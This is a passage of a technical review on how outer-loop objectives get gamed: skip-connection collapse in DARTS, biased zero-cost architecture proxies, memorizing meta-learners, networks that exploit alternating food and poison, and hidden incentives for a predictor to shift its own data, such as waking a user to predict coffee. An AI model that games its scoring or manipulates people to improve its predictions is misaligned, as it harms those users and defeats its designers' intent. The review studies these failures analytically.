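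These explanations are compatible, and the evidence doesn't clearly distinguish them. A direct test would be to fully train the weights of one mixture dominated by skip connections and another dominated by convolutions, then compare their validation losses. If the skip-heavy mixture still had the lower loss, the problem would be the objective.

### A preference for wide, shallow cells

Searches can also favour easily trained networks without collapsing. Shu, Wang and Cai (2019), in *Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search*, examined cells from five popular searches and found that the cells tended to be wide and shallow. They define depth as the number of connections on the longest path from an input to the output. Width is the number of intermediate nodes that take data directly from the cell's inputs, where nodes that also take data from other intermediate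 nodes count as a fraction. The cell that DARTS found has depth 3 and width 3.5, in a search space where the minimum depth is 2 and the maximum width is 4.

To find out why searches choose such cells, Shu and colleagues compared them with random variants. They kept each cell's operations and the order of its nodes, but drew the source of each connection at random from the earlier nodes. They stacked 20 copies of each cell and trained the networks without regularization, which is normally used to limit overfitting. The original DARTS cell converged fastest and most steadily, and its variants converged more slowly the deeper and narrower they were. At ten times the usual learning rate, one of the deeper variants failed to train.

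They also kept the connections and drew the operations at random, which hardly changed how fast the networks converged. This seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' result, but the experiment probably didn't test the effect of skip connections, because a random draw from the full list of operations rarely fills a cell with them.

To compare final accuracy, Shu and colleagues restored the regularization and trained 13 variants of each cell. The original cells did about as well as most of their variants or better, but some variants beat the original for every cell except AmoebaNet's, which came from an evolutionary search. They also rewired the five cells to be as wide and shallow as possible. Test error fell for all five on CIFAR-100, but it rose for four of them on CIFAR-10 and for all five on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. All the changes were smaller than one percentage point,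 so the preference for wide, shallow cells reduces accuracy much less than the skip-connection collapse does.

A search does not need shared weights to develop the preference. The search that produced AmoebaNet trained its candidates for only a few epochs before comparing them, which also favours fast convergence, much as a short horizon favours the wrong learning rate. If accuracy after a few epochs is the score as written, the fault is (a). In DARTS it is (b), because the written objective assumes full training. (The next section covers scores that designers compute without any training.)

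### Whether the repairs correct the score

The simplest repair is to stop the search early. Engineers can't use the supernet's validation error to decide when to stop, because the search is designed to lower that error. Zela and colleagues instead averaged the largest curvature over several epochs, stopped when that average had grown by more than a third in five epochs, and went back to the architecture from five epochs earlier. This improved the average result in all 12 combinations of search space and dataset. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, the average error in S1 fell from 9.88% to 2.80%. But early stopping doesn't change the score the search optimizes, and in S3 it still produced a cell of skip connections.

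Regularizing the supernet during the search changes its score. Zela and colleagues tested this on disparity estimation, the task of estimating how far each point shifts between two views of a scene. They distorted the search images more strongly by raising the augmentation factor from 0.5 to 2.0. The supernet's validation error rose from 3.28 to 7.45, but the retrained network's test error fell from 3.37 to 2.33. Choosing the setting with the lower supernet error would therefore have produced the worse network.

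Chen and Hsieh's perturbation method also changes the score. Before each weight update, it shifts the architecture numbers slightly, either at random or in the direction that raises the loss most (the worst case). The weights then have to work for nearby mixtures too, so the supernet's loss becomes a better guide to how well the network that remains after selection will perform. The worst-case version had the lowest error in 11 of 12 comparisons with other regularization methods. In searches of 100 epochs, twice the usual length, its test error was still falling after epoch 80. This is better evidence that the method fixes the original fault than a good result from a short search, because the fault gets worse as the search continues. The worst-case version took 16 hours, twice as long as DARTS.

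Chu and Zhang add random noise to the output of each skip connection. The noise makes the connection less useful for training the supernet, but because it averages zero, it leaves the expected gradient roughly unchanged. The method targets an operation already known to be a problem. In S4, which has no skip connections, Chu and Zhang had to add noise to every operation instead.

Other repairs limit skip connections directly. Liang and colleagues stop the search once a normal cell contains two, a limit they took from an earlier method that had imposed it by hand. The limit takes effect at about the time the ranking of the convolutions stops changing, which is an independent reason to stop there. They had also tried changing the learning rate, splitting the data differently and randomly disabling skip connections, but these only delayed the collapse. With their stopping rule, they reached a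 test error of 2.32% on CIFAR-10.

A hand-written limit mostly hides the fault, because it prevents one bad choice but the search still ranks everything else by the same score. Zhou and colleagues gave each operation its own on-off gate and penalized skip connections twice as heavily as other operations. The search stopped filling cells with skip connections but began using the zero operation to cut links between neighbouring nodes, which made the cells shallow. Shallow cells also train quickly, so the search was still favouring fast training. Zhou and colleagues had to add another term that rewarded long paths.

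Li and colleagues object that rules like these depend on thresholds and human expectations about the final network, and compare using them to consulting the test set. Their own method leaves skip connections out of the supernet, so the supernet can't benefit from them. In the terms of the incentive view, this hides the incentive instead of penalizing the behaviour. After the search, the method gives weaker convolutions fewer channels and fills the remaining ones with skip connections. The final network therefore keeps some of the proportions learned in the search, which narrows the gap between the mixture and the cell. But people still decided in advance how skip connections should enter the network.

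Good results on the dataset used to develop a search method are weak evidence that a fix to the method has worked. In the original DARTS space, Zela and colleagues' regularized version was no better than DARTS on CIFAR-10 (2.95% error against 2.91%), but on CIFAR-100 it reduced the error from 20.58% to 18.01%. DARTS was developed on CIFAR-10, and its settings, including the length of the search, already suited that dataset.

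These tests date from 2019 to 2022, but *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a review, still describes DARTS in its original form, with alternating updates and a final choice of the operation with the highest weight. Anyone using that form can check for the collapse by extracting cells at several points in the search, retraining them, and seeing whether they improve as the supernet's loss falls.

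## Architecture scores computed without training

DARTS trains a supernet, but some searches train nothing. They give each candidate architecture random weights, pass a small batch of inputs through it, and compute a number, called a zero-cost proxy, meant to predict how accurate the network would be after training. This usually takes a few seconds. *Bayesian Optimization in Sequence-to-Architecture Latent Space for Zero-Shot NAS* (2026) describes a current method whose entire search phase optimizes such a proxy. Because these searches train no networks, any fault must lie in the proxy or in how the search uses it.

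### Two scores, and one worked by hand

Many proxies come from pruning, which removes weights that a network can do without. Pruning methods estimate how much each weight matters, and architecture searches add up those estimates over the whole network. Others are simpler. Li, Hoang and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search*, a review, define the gradient norm as

$$G=\sum_{i=1}^{D}\big\|\nabla_{\theta_i}L\big\|_2,$$

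where D is the number of layers, θ_i is the weights of layer i, and L is the loss on one batch. They class it as a measure of how easily a network will train.

Synflow uses no data. It makes every weight positive, removes the nonlinear functions and normalization, feeds in ones, and adds up the outputs to get R. The score is then

$$R=\mathbf 1^{\top}|W_D|\cdots|W_1|\,\mathbf 1,\qquad \text{Synflow}=\sum_{w}|w|\,\frac{\partial R}{\partial |w|},$$

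with the second sum running over all the weights.

For example, a network might have two inputs, two hidden units and one output, with incoming weights of 1 and 0.5 for each hidden unit and outgoing weights of 1. Each hidden unit then outputs 1.5, so R = 3. The output layer's terms add up to 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 and the first layer's to 1 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 3, so the score is 6. Every layer contributes R because R is proportional to the weights of any one layer.

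Adding a second hidden layer with the same weights as the first raises R to 4.5, because the new layer's units output 2.25. Three layers now contribute, so the score is 13.5. Another such layer raises it to 27. Adding a third unit with similar weights to the original network's single hidden layer instead gives 9. These changes raise the score without making the network better at anything, and the calculation doesn't involve a task.

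Ning, Tang and colleagues (2020) show in *Evaluating Efficient Performance Estimators of Neural Architectures* that inserting a layer of width K into a fully connected network with a common random initialization multiplies the expected gradients of the related weights by about 1.2√K, or almost tenfold for 64 units. They conclude that Synflow favours more layers by design, and it gave its top scores to the largest architectures on all three cell-based benchmarks they examined. Most of the other proxies they tested also depended little on the data, since replacing the images with random noise left the rankings much the same.

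### How well the scores agree with accuracy

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that both put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Spearman's ρ uses the difference d between each item's two ranks:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Suppose a proxy ranks four networks correctly except that it swaps the best two. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so Kendall's τ = 0.67 and Spearman's ρ = 0.8. Both correlations are fairly high, even though the proxy has picked the wrong network.

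Researchers can calculate τ wherever the trained accuracies are already known, as in NAS-Bench-201. Ning and colleagues found a τ of 0.61 there for parameter count, 0.57 for Synflow and 0.40 for the gradient norm. NASWOT, which measures how differently an untrained network's units switch on for different images, also reached 0.61, as did a count of the layers containing ReLU, the function that switches the units on or off. In the larger DARTS space, parameter count scored 0.52, Synflow 0.20 and the gradient norm 0.07.

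Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their review. Parameter count generally worked best on NAS-Bench-201, and it also tracked accuracy better than the proxies across 200 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Their explanation is that a larger network can represent more functions and, at a similar depth, usually trains more easily, whereas most proxies capture only one of those properties. One exception was a proxy based on gradients with respect to the input, which consistently did better than parameter count on tasks such as labelling every pixel of an image.

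*CoRA-NAS* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) recomputed most of the known proxies under one protocol. It compared search spaces in which the wiring or the task varies with one in which only the layer widths vary. The table gives Spearman's ρ for some of the proxies.

| Score | NAS-Bench-201 | NAS-Bench-101 | TransNAS-Bench-101 | Widths only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 0.724 | 0.397 | 0.510 | 0.824 |
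| Synflow | 0.759 | 0.344 | 0.555 | 0.891 |
| Gradient norm | 0.470 | 0.188 | 0.461 | 0.488 |
| NASWOT | 0.759 | 0.309 | 0.469 | 0.488 |
| ZiCo | 0.790 | 0.621 | 0.568 | 0.841 |
| CoRA-NAS, with brief training | 0.946 | 0.715 | 0.786 | 0.894 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that no single proxy robustly beats parameter count across both kinds of space. This is true of most of the scores, but in their results ZiCo, a score based on gradient statistics, beats parameter count in all four columns. Its lead is 0.017 where only widths vary, so the conclusion depends on how large a lead must be to count as robust. Parameter count is itself a poor guide on NAS-Bench-101. CoRA-NAS combines five existing scores, then briefly trains a sample of the architectures, using about 1% of the compute needed to train the whole space. Without that training, its combined score was also lower than parameter count's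 on the widths-only space (0.747 against 0.824).

### Measuring the bias and taking it out

A proxy can correlate with size without being defective, since larger networks are often more accurate. It is therefore useful to compare a proxy's bias with the bias of accuracy itself. Krishnakumar, White and colleagues (2022) made this comparison possible on a large scale in *NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero* by computing 13 proxies, including parameter count, over 28 combinations of search space and task. They measured bias with the Pearson correlation, which uses the values themselves instead of their ranks.

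In the DARTS space, the proxies Zen-score and NASWOT had correlations of 0.99 and 0.95 with the number of parameters, so they were little more than parameter counts there. The correlation was 0.62 for Synflow, 0.51 for the gradient norm, and 0.47 for accuracy itself. Several other proxies had almost no size bias.

The proxies' biases towards particular operations also depended on the search space. NASWOT's scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the surplus of convolutions over pooling operations in the DARTS space, but only 0.06 on NAS-Bench-201. Most proxies gave lower scores to architectures with more skip connections, although the number of skip connections had little relation to accuracy. The DARTS search method had the opposite fault and selected too many skip connections.

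To reduce a bias, Krishnakumar and colleagues divided each score f(a) by the biased quantity b(a) plus a constant:

$$f'(a)=\frac{f(a)}{b(a)+C}.$$

They set C either to remove as much of the bias as possible or to match the bias of accuracy. The table shows the correlation between score and accuracy before and after this adjustment.

| Score and space | Bias corrected | Before | Bias removed | Bias matched |
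|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synflow, NAS-Bench-201, CIFAR-100 | Number of active operations | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Synflow, NAS-Bench-201, small ImageNet | Number of active operations | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| NASWOT, DARTS space | Convolutions over pooling | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.14 |

Synflow became less accurate when the bias was removed entirely but kept much of its accuracy, so it measures something besides the number of operations. NASWOT lost nearly all of its accuracy. The division is crude and may have destroyed other information along with the bias, so this result doesn't show that a preference for convolutions was NASWOT's only useful signal in the DARTS space. Even matching the bias to that of accuracy, which should have been harmless, cut the correlation to 0.14.

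### Why the top of the ranking is different

An architecture search needs to find one of the few best networks, not rank the whole space. A high overall correlation gives little assurance that the search will find one.

Part of the reason is statistical. If score and accuracy are jointly normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8, the correlation among the most accurate 5% of architectures is only about 0.44. This happens because the accuracies in that group are close together, while the errors in the score are just as large. Li and colleagues found large drops of this kind for most proxies and for parameter count.

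Under the same bell curve, about half of the top 5% by score would also be in the top 5% by accuracy. On NAS-Bench-201, Ning and colleagues found a ρ of 0.80 for NASWOT but an overlap of only 16%, so random error can't be the whole explanation. They also found that NASWOT gave higher scores to 1×1 convolutions, which look at one position in the image at a time, than to 3×3 convolutions, which also take in the neighbouring positions. Each convolution of either kind adds one ReLU layer. A score closely tied to the number of ReLU layers can therefore rank most pairs of architectures correctly, by separating those with many convolutions from those with few, but still fail to distinguish good architectures from very good ones.

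In *ZAPS* (Touayouch, Najem and Benjelloun, 2026), NASWOT had the best correlation with accuracy of the 13 proxies on CIFAR-10, at 0.775 over the whole of NAS-Bench-201, but its 200 highest-scoring architectures included none of the 100 most accurate. A random 200 included 1.4 of them on average, and the best network in a random batch was usually slightly better than the best in NASWOT's. Synflow's top 200 included 22 of the best 100. Multiplying the ranks from all 13 proxies gave a top 200 with none of them, which Touayouch and colleagues attribute to correlated proxies reinforcing one another's errors.

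A method can rank architectures better overall and still choose a worse one. On the widths-only space, CoRA-NAS's brief training raised the average ρ from 0.747 to 0.894. But on CIFAR-100, one misleading early training curve led it to rank first an architecture that reached only 67.6% accuracy. The architecture ranked first without the training reached 70.1%.

### Weak scores and gamed scores

A score that mostly reflects parameter count is a weak measure because it adds little to what a designer can already see in the architecture. We would call the score gamed only if we saw search raise it while accuracy stalled or fell.

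The direct test is to track both the search's objective and the trained accuracy as the search proceeds, as Zela and colleagues did for DARTS. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment for zero-cost proxies. It would take little compute, since a researcher could run a search on NAS-Bench-201 and look up both the proxy score and the trained accuracy at every step.

The available results mostly give the accuracy of the networks that searches end on. Li and colleagues ran evolutionary searches of up to 10,000 steps on several scores, with the same compute limit for the networks, and trained the winners on ImageNet. The Synflow search ended at 70.0% accuracy, the gradient-norm search at 71.5%, and the search on parameter count at 72.9%. The best proxy reached 73.6%, and a search with shared weights reached 74.4%. Synflow was clearly a worse guide than parameter count, but these figures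 can't show whether accuracy fell as the Synflow score rose or just climbed more slowly.

The best evidence that these scores can be exploited involves the gradient norm and two related scores, SNIP and Fisher. On NAS-Bench-201, the same architecture ranked first on all three: a plain chain of three 3×3 convolutions with an accuracy of 88.52%. When Ning and colleagues added one skip connection from the cell's input to its output, accuracy rose to 93.99%, but the gradient norm fell from 1,922 to 18.74 and SNIP from 3,063 to 36.66.

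The chain scores so well because its gradients explode. SNIP values grow about 405-fold from the last convolution in the cells to the first, compared with 5-fold when the skip connection is present. Gradients this large are a symptom of a network that trains badly, but they raise the score.

In reverse, this single edit multiplies the gradient norm by about 100 and lowers accuracy by more than five points. A search that scores architectures by gradient norm, mutates the highest scorers and returns the best of all would keep that edit if it came across it. *AZ-NAS* (2024) searches this way, but with a different score. A final check by the same score would not catch the mistake. *Understanding and Accelerating Neural Architecture Search with Training-Free and Theory-Grounded Metrics* (2021), for example, selects its final network by the same three rankings that guide its evolution.

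This is fault (a), since the chain is the true optimum of the score. The score correlates positively with accuracy overall, so a designer who checked only that correlation would have no warning. Synflow on NAS-Bench-201 is the reverse case, since its size bias is plain but its top 200 included the most accurate architecture in the space. It did much worse in the DARTS space, where only 2% of its top 5% were in the true top 5%, less than half the 5% expected by chance.

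A score can also be negatively correlated with performance. Yang and colleagues report that MeCo, one of the strongest proxies on NAS-Bench-201, had a ρ of about −0.89 on the widths-only space. A search for high MeCo scores there would move toward the worst networks from the start. Training a handful of architectures would reveal that error, whereas the exploding chain only shows up when someone trains the top scorers.

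Proxies are more useful when a search combines them with some training results. Krishnakumar and colleagues fitted a model to 100 trained architectures from NAS-Bench-201 and used it to predict the CIFAR-100 accuracies of others. Adding the 13 proxy scores to the architecture descriptions raised ρ from 0.64 to 0.91. With 200 trained architectures, ZAPS found 52 of the best 100 on CIFAR-10, compared with 22 for Synflow. In both cases, the model learns from actual accuracies how much weight to give each score.

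*Resource-Efficient Iterative LLM-Based NAS with Feedback Memory* (2026) does not use these proxies, noting that even a rank correlation of 0.82 leaves about a third of the variance unexplained. It scores each network by its validation accuracy after one epoch of training. This measures real learning, but it again favors networks that merely train quickly.

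## Meta-learners that score well without learning from the new task

The outer loops described so far chose something that helps an ordinary network train. In few-shot meta-learning, the outer loop trains the network itself to learn a new task from a few examples. But a network can score well during meta-training without using those examples.

### Support sets and query sets

A few-shot task has a support set of labelled examples to learn from and a query set to test what was learned. Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters, is a common source of tasks. In a 20-way, one-shot task, the support set has one drawing of each of 20 characters, and the system must match new drawings to them. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time. Researchers meta-train the system on many such tasks, then test it on characters it has never seen.

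MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning) learns starting weights θ, which a few gradient steps on the support set turn into weights φ for the new task. With a single step,

$$\phi=\theta-\alpha\nabla L_{\text{support}}(\theta),\qquad \min_\theta\ \sum_{\text{tasks}}L_{\text{query}}(\phi).$$

A conditional neural process (CNP) adapts without changing its weights. One part of the network, h, converts each support example into a list of numbers, and an aggregator a combines the lists into a summary φ. Another part, g, makes a prediction from the summary and the query input x*:

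$$\phi=a\big(h(x_1,y_1),\dots,h(x_K,y_K)\big),\qquad \hat y^*=g(x^*,\phi).$$

In both methods, the meta-objective depends only on how good the query predictions are, so it doesn't require them to use the support set.

### The memorization problem

*Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) showed that a meta-learner can ignore the support set when a single function solves every training task. In the paper's main example, each task is about one object, such as a particular sofa. The network sees pictures of the object at various angles and must predict how far each is rotated from the object's reference position. For a new object, only the support set reveals that position. But with only 50 training objects, the network can recognize each one from the query picture and store its reference position in the weights. It then predicts angles accurately for the training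 objects but can't do so for new ones.

Yin and colleagues call memorization complete when

$$I(\hat y^*;\,D\mid x^*,\theta)=0,$$

where D is the support set and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In words, once we know the query input and the trained weights, the support set tells us nothing more about the prediction. Swapping in a different support set would leave the answer unchanged.

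This differs from ordinary overfitting because the network may do well on new pictures of the training objects. It is harmless if the query input contains everything needed for the right answer, but harmful if the answer depends on the support set, which the network isn't using. Yin and colleagues give the example of a system that suggests prescriptions and treats each patient as a separate task. The system could learn to recognize the training patients and ignore their medical histories. It would then be no better for a new patient than a model trained on everyone's pooled data.

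*Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* (Rajendran, Irpan and Jang, 2020) gives a smaller example. Each task is a sine curve, y = A sin(x − φ), where φ is now the phase, and each training curve has its own interval of x, with gaps between the intervals. For example, inputs from 1 to 1.5 might always come with A = 2 and φ = 0, and inputs from 2 to 2.5 with A = 4 and φ = 1. The right answer is then 1.86 at x = 1.2 and 3.73 at x = 2.2. One continuous function can fit both pieces, so a network can predict y from x alone. If a new task puts a curve with A = 4 and φ = 0 on the first interval, the right answer at x = 1.2 becomes 3.73, but a network that has memorized the training curves still gives 1.86.

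### What the experiments found

Yin and colleagues rescaled the angles to run from 0 to 10, trained on 50 objects and tested on 15 others. MAML's mean squared error on the new objects was 5.39, and the CNP's was 8.48. If the angles were spread evenly, always answering 5 would give an error of about 8.3, so the CNP had learned nothing useful about new objects. Standard ways of limiting overfitting helped only a little. For example, weight decay, which keeps weights small, lowered the CNP's error to 6.86.

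They also gave fixed labels to the classes in two image collections, so that a given character, for instance, was always number 7. The table shows accuracy in percent. The "before adapting" column gives MAML's accuracy on training tasks before it took any steps on the support set. If MAML relies on that set, this accuracy should be no better than chance.

| Task | Chance | MAML before adapting, training tasks | MAML, new tasks | Regularized MAML, new tasks |
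|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, 1 example | 5 | 99.2 | 7.8 | 83.3 |
| Omniglot, 5 examples | 5 | 45.1 | 50.7 | 94.1 |
| Mini-ImageNet, 1 example | 20 | 99.4 | 26.3 | 43.6 |
| Mini-ImageNet, 5 examples | 20 | 21.0 | 41.6 | 53.8 |

The one-example rows are clear cases of memorization. In the last row, MAML started at about chance, so it did use the support set, but it still did worse on new tasks than a simple nearest-neighbour method, which reached 51.0%. Rajendran and colleagues call this second problem learner overfitting, in which the system learns from the support set in the training tasks but its way of learning doesn't carry over to new ones. In their Mini-ImageNet runs with fixed labels, changing only the random seed could change which of the two problems appeared.

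Fixed labels don't always lower accuracy much. With five classes per task and early stopping, Rajendran and colleagues reached 98.1% on new Omniglot characters with fixed labels and 98.7% with the usual shuffled ones. They attribute this result to Omniglot having enough training data for the easier task.

### A penalty and a way around it

Yin and colleagues reasoned that a memorizing network has to store more information than one that adapts, since its weights must contain the answers for every training task. Their regularized version therefore charges for stored information:

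$$L_{\text{query}}+\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big).$$

The weights θ are now random draws from a distribution q that training adjusts. The second term penalizes q for moving away from a standard bell curve, which limits what the weights can store. It applies only to weights that take no part in adapting to the support set. The penalty cut the pose error from 5.39 to 2.26 for MAML and from 8.48 to 2.89 for the CNP.

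An earlier form of the penalty was less reliable. It limited how much information about the query image could pass through a noisy internal code to the prediction, but did not constrain the weights. Whether training ended in memorization or adaptation depended on the learning rate, and runs with lower training loss had higher test error.

Yin and colleagues hypothesize that the code can hold just the finished answer. An angle given to the nearest tenth on their scale takes fewer than 7 bits, whereas the picture has 16,384 pixels, so a network that works out the angle before the restricted point incurs almost no penalty. It meets the limit without using the support set, so the limit fails to make the network learn from it. Penalizing the weights prevents this, because a function that turns pictures of 50 objects into the right angles needs a lot of stored information even if its output is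 short.

The size of the improvement is less certain than it appears in the table. Rajendran and colleagues had difficulty reproducing the error of 2.26, even with the public code and settings that Yin's team suggested by email. They also found that weight decay had raised the MAML baseline's error from 3.74 to 5.39, so part of the gap came from a poorly tuned baseline.

Another remedy also changes the training procedure. Pan, Rajak and Shrivastava (2021), in *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness*, observed that when MAML memorizes, its adapted weights stay close to the starting weights and to one another. They added a reward for adapted weights that differ between tasks, and reported an accuracy gain of about 36% on Omniglot. This reward is itself a proxy for learning from the new task, since weights can move apart without changing the predictions.

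Gogoi, Tiwari and Verma (2024), in *Perturbing the Gradient for Alleviating Meta Overfitting*, add random noise to the gradient steps so that training may settle on a solution other than memorization, which they picture as the lowest point in the loss. This works only if the optimizer misses this best-scoring solution. Wu and colleagues warned against relying on similar luck when tuning learning rates.

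### Shuffled labels and random offsets

The usual remedy in classification is to change which label each class gets from task to task. If a character is number 7 in one task and number 12 in the next, the model can't determine its label from the picture alone and needs the support set. Yin and colleagues call such tasks mutually exclusive, meaning that no single function can solve them all.

Rajendran and colleagues measured the effect of fixed tasks on Mini-ImageNet, with five classes and one example of each. MAML reached 30.2% accuracy when both the groups of classes and their labels were fixed, 42.7% when only the labels changed, and 46.0% when the groups changed too. Most of the gain therefore came from removing the shortcut that fixed labels allow, and a smaller part came from more varied tasks. Two methods that classify by similarity gained nothing from shuffled labels, because their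 comparisons don't use the labels, but they gained about five and six points from new groups.

Shuffling doesn't work everywhere. An angle is a quantity, not one of several interchangeable names, and nobody can assign drugs to symptoms at random and still have a sensible prescription task. For problems with numerical answers, Rajendran and colleagues proposed adding the same random number ε to every label in a task, in both the support set and the query set. They compare ε to an encryption key that the network has to recover from the support set. If X is the input, Y the original label and Y′ the altered one, then

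$$H(Y'\mid X)=H(Y\mid X)+H(\varepsilon),$$

where H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty. The formula holds when the input and the altered label together determine ε and the original label. With four equally likely values of ε, each query label has 2 extra bits of uncertainty, and the network can get those bits only from the support set.

This method, called meta-augmentation, lowered MAML's pose error from 3.74 to 2.34. Offsets drawn from a continuous range added so much noise that MAML fit even the training tasks poorly, so the team used a few fixed values instead.

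Under the formula, a network needs some information from the support set to predict well, but it may not learn the skill its designers want. In the sine example, a network could still memorize the training curves and use the support set only to find the offset. The method suits pose prediction better, because the unknown reference position of a new object also shifts all its angles by a constant. Finding a random offset is therefore close to the skill that new objects require.

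### Alternating food and poison

Designers who remove one shortcut can leave another in place. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes such a case under the title "Why Learn When You Can Oscillate?". Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune were studying catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new destroys earlier knowledge. Evolution, the outer loop, designed small neural networks whose connections could change during an agent's lifetime. This lifetime learning was the inner loop.

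Each agent encountered a series of objects several times and received a reward or punishment for eating them. The researchers randomly changed which objects were edible in each generation. Like shuffling labels, this prevented evolution from building the answers into the networks.

High-scoring networks evolved with almost no connections or internal neurons, and they ignored most of what the agent could sense. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so a network could get every answer right by expecting the opposite of its most recent reward, whatever object was in front of it. Randomizing the order fixed the problem, because the alternating rule is then right only about half the time if food and poison are equally common.

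Yin and colleagues' definition would not have covered this failure. The network's answer depended on the last reward, which was part of its experience of the new task, so the mutual information was not zero. But the network hadn't learned which objects were poisonous. A system can use its experience without learning the intended thing from it, and here only changing the order of the objects revealed the difference.

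### How many tasks a transformer needs

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, can also adapt with fixed weights by using examples in their input, which researchers call in-context learning. A transformer trained on few tasks usually shows a milder form of recall, in which it uses the examples only to identify which training task they came from.

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) trained transformers on different numbers of linear regression tasks. Transformers trained on up to about 64 tasks performed almost as well on those tasks as the ideal method that knows the full list, but could not solve new ones. Above roughly 2,900 tasks, their learning curves looked like those of a model trained on unlimited tasks, even when training was four times as long.

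The threshold number of distinct training tasks depends on the problem. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) studies a simplified transformer whose threshold equals the number of input dimensions, regardless of the test tasks. It can also take time to tell whether a model is learning to generalize. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), training loss fell steadily in every case, but test loss rose with 10 distinct training prompts and fell with 100.

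Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied a two-layer transformer trained on sequences from Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one. They found two thresholds in the number of training chains. With fewer than about 94, the network learned to recognize the training chains and never handled new ones. Between 94 and about 7,000, it first learned a general rule and later shifted towards recalling the training chains. Above 7,000, it should keep the general rule indefinitely. They estimated this upper threshold from how the delay before recall grew with the number of chains.

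Gibson and colleagues attribute the lower threshold to a race between two circuits in the network, one for a general rule and one for recall of stored chains. The general-rule circuit finds earlier occurrences of the current state and looks up what followed them. When the researchers slowed the learning of this circuit, the threshold roughly doubled. When they gave the network the identity of the current chain, the threshold rose about tenfold, since recall became much easier to learn. The upper threshold seems to depend on how many chains the network can store.

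A theory from October 2026 predicts when each kind of solution appears. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, generate documents of T words from a vocabulary of K words. Each document has one of D topics, and a topic is simply a set of word frequencies. For an unfamiliar topic, the best prediction after t words is

$$P(\text{next word is }a)=\frac{C_a+1}{t+K},$$

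where C_a is the number of times a has already appeared. With a vocabulary of two words, this is the slot-machine estimate from earlier in the report. A network can do better on the training topics by storing their word frequencies and identifying the topic, but it needs more data to learn them. The two solutions appear at about

$$N_{\text{context}}\approx\frac{K^2}{2TG},\qquad N_{\text{stored}}\approx\frac{DK}{T}$$

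training documents, where G is the average improvement of the counting rule over an even guess. For K = 32, D = 512 and T = 128, these come to about 17 and 128 documents. Four times as many topics would raise the second number to 512 and leave the first unchanged.

Trained transformers matched both predictions. As the number of documents grew, their loss on new topics first fell and then rose, while their loss on training topics kept falling. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that the ability to handle new topics is bound to fade as data accumulates, unless something limits the network's size or training. Such a limit may explain why longer training made no difference in the regression experiments. Cagnetta and Christensen also object to calling the later solution memorization, because the network stores topics, not individual documents, and handles new documents on those topics very well.

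### Whether the objective or the tasks are at fault

Misestimation, fault (b), can't explain these failures. In the pose experiments, runs that ended in memorization had lower training error than runs that adapted, so a more accurate outer loop would have favoured memorization even more.

We can distinguish fault (a) from fault (c) by asking whether more tasks from the same source would help. In pose prediction they should, because storing the reference positions of a million objects is much harder than learning to read one from the support set. The transformer results support this, since the general rule became the better or easier solution once there were enough distinct tasks. Memorization is therefore mainly fault (c), meta-overfitting, although adding an information penalty to the score also reduces it.

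The alternating networks are closer to fault (a). Edible objects were newly chosen in every generation, but more generations of the same kind would not have helped, because food and poison alternated in all of them. Reversing the last reward gave a perfect score on the whole distribution of tasks, not just on the ones used in the search, so Lehman and colleagues list the case among misspecified fitness functions. The repair changed the order of the objects but not the scoring formula, so the case counts as gaming in the strict sense only if we treat the way the tasks were generated as part of the objective.

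Neither failure is good evidence about learners with goals. A memorizing network that scores 7.8% on new characters has no skill there to direct toward a goal, so its failure is ordinary poor transfer. The alternating networks are more instructive because they looked competent. An observer who saw only their scores could reasonably have said that they learned what was edible and sought it out, and this behavioural objective would have matched everything they did until the order changed. Researchers need to rule out such a shortcut before attributing an objective to any meta-trained agent, including the reinforcement learners discussed later.

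Gibson and colleagues ran the kind of test suggested earlier for a represented objective, but they applied it to their transformer's representation of its current task rather than of an objective. In its recall phase, the network summarizes the sequence in an internal vector that identifies the chain. When the researchers replaced this vector with one from a different chain, the network's predictions followed the second chain.

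## Outer loops that reward changing the data

The networks that relied on food and poison alternating had no control over the order of the objects. Many systems do affect the data they receive later, so they can also score well by changing that data. A 2019 reading-group summary of *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, a paper Shane Legg co-wrote, describes a program that predicts when someone will want coffee. The person has coffee in the morning, so the program can improve its predictions by waking them when they try to sleep in.

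An outer loop can favour changing the data even when the inner loop trains only for good predictions. The two loops then push the learner in opposite directions, so researchers can see which loop its behaviour follows.

### Data that depend on the learner

Krueger and colleagues use *auto-induced distributional shift* to mean a change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes. Snow changes the inputs to a crash predictor trained on summer data, but this shift isn't auto-induced because the predictor didn't cause the snow. A news site that publishes inflammatory articles may drive away moderate readers, which changes who visits (covariate shift). If the site shows its readers a false story, they may come to believe the story and want more like it, which changes what a given reader clicks on (concept shift).

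Designers want some shifts in the data. A good collision alarm, for example, makes collisions rarer. *Generalizing in the Real World with Representation Learning* (Maharaj, 2022) describes a predictor of Covid-19 risk for contact tracing. If the predictor worked, it would prevent infections, and the pattern of cases would no longer match its training data. Maharaj's team therefore retrained it repeatedly.

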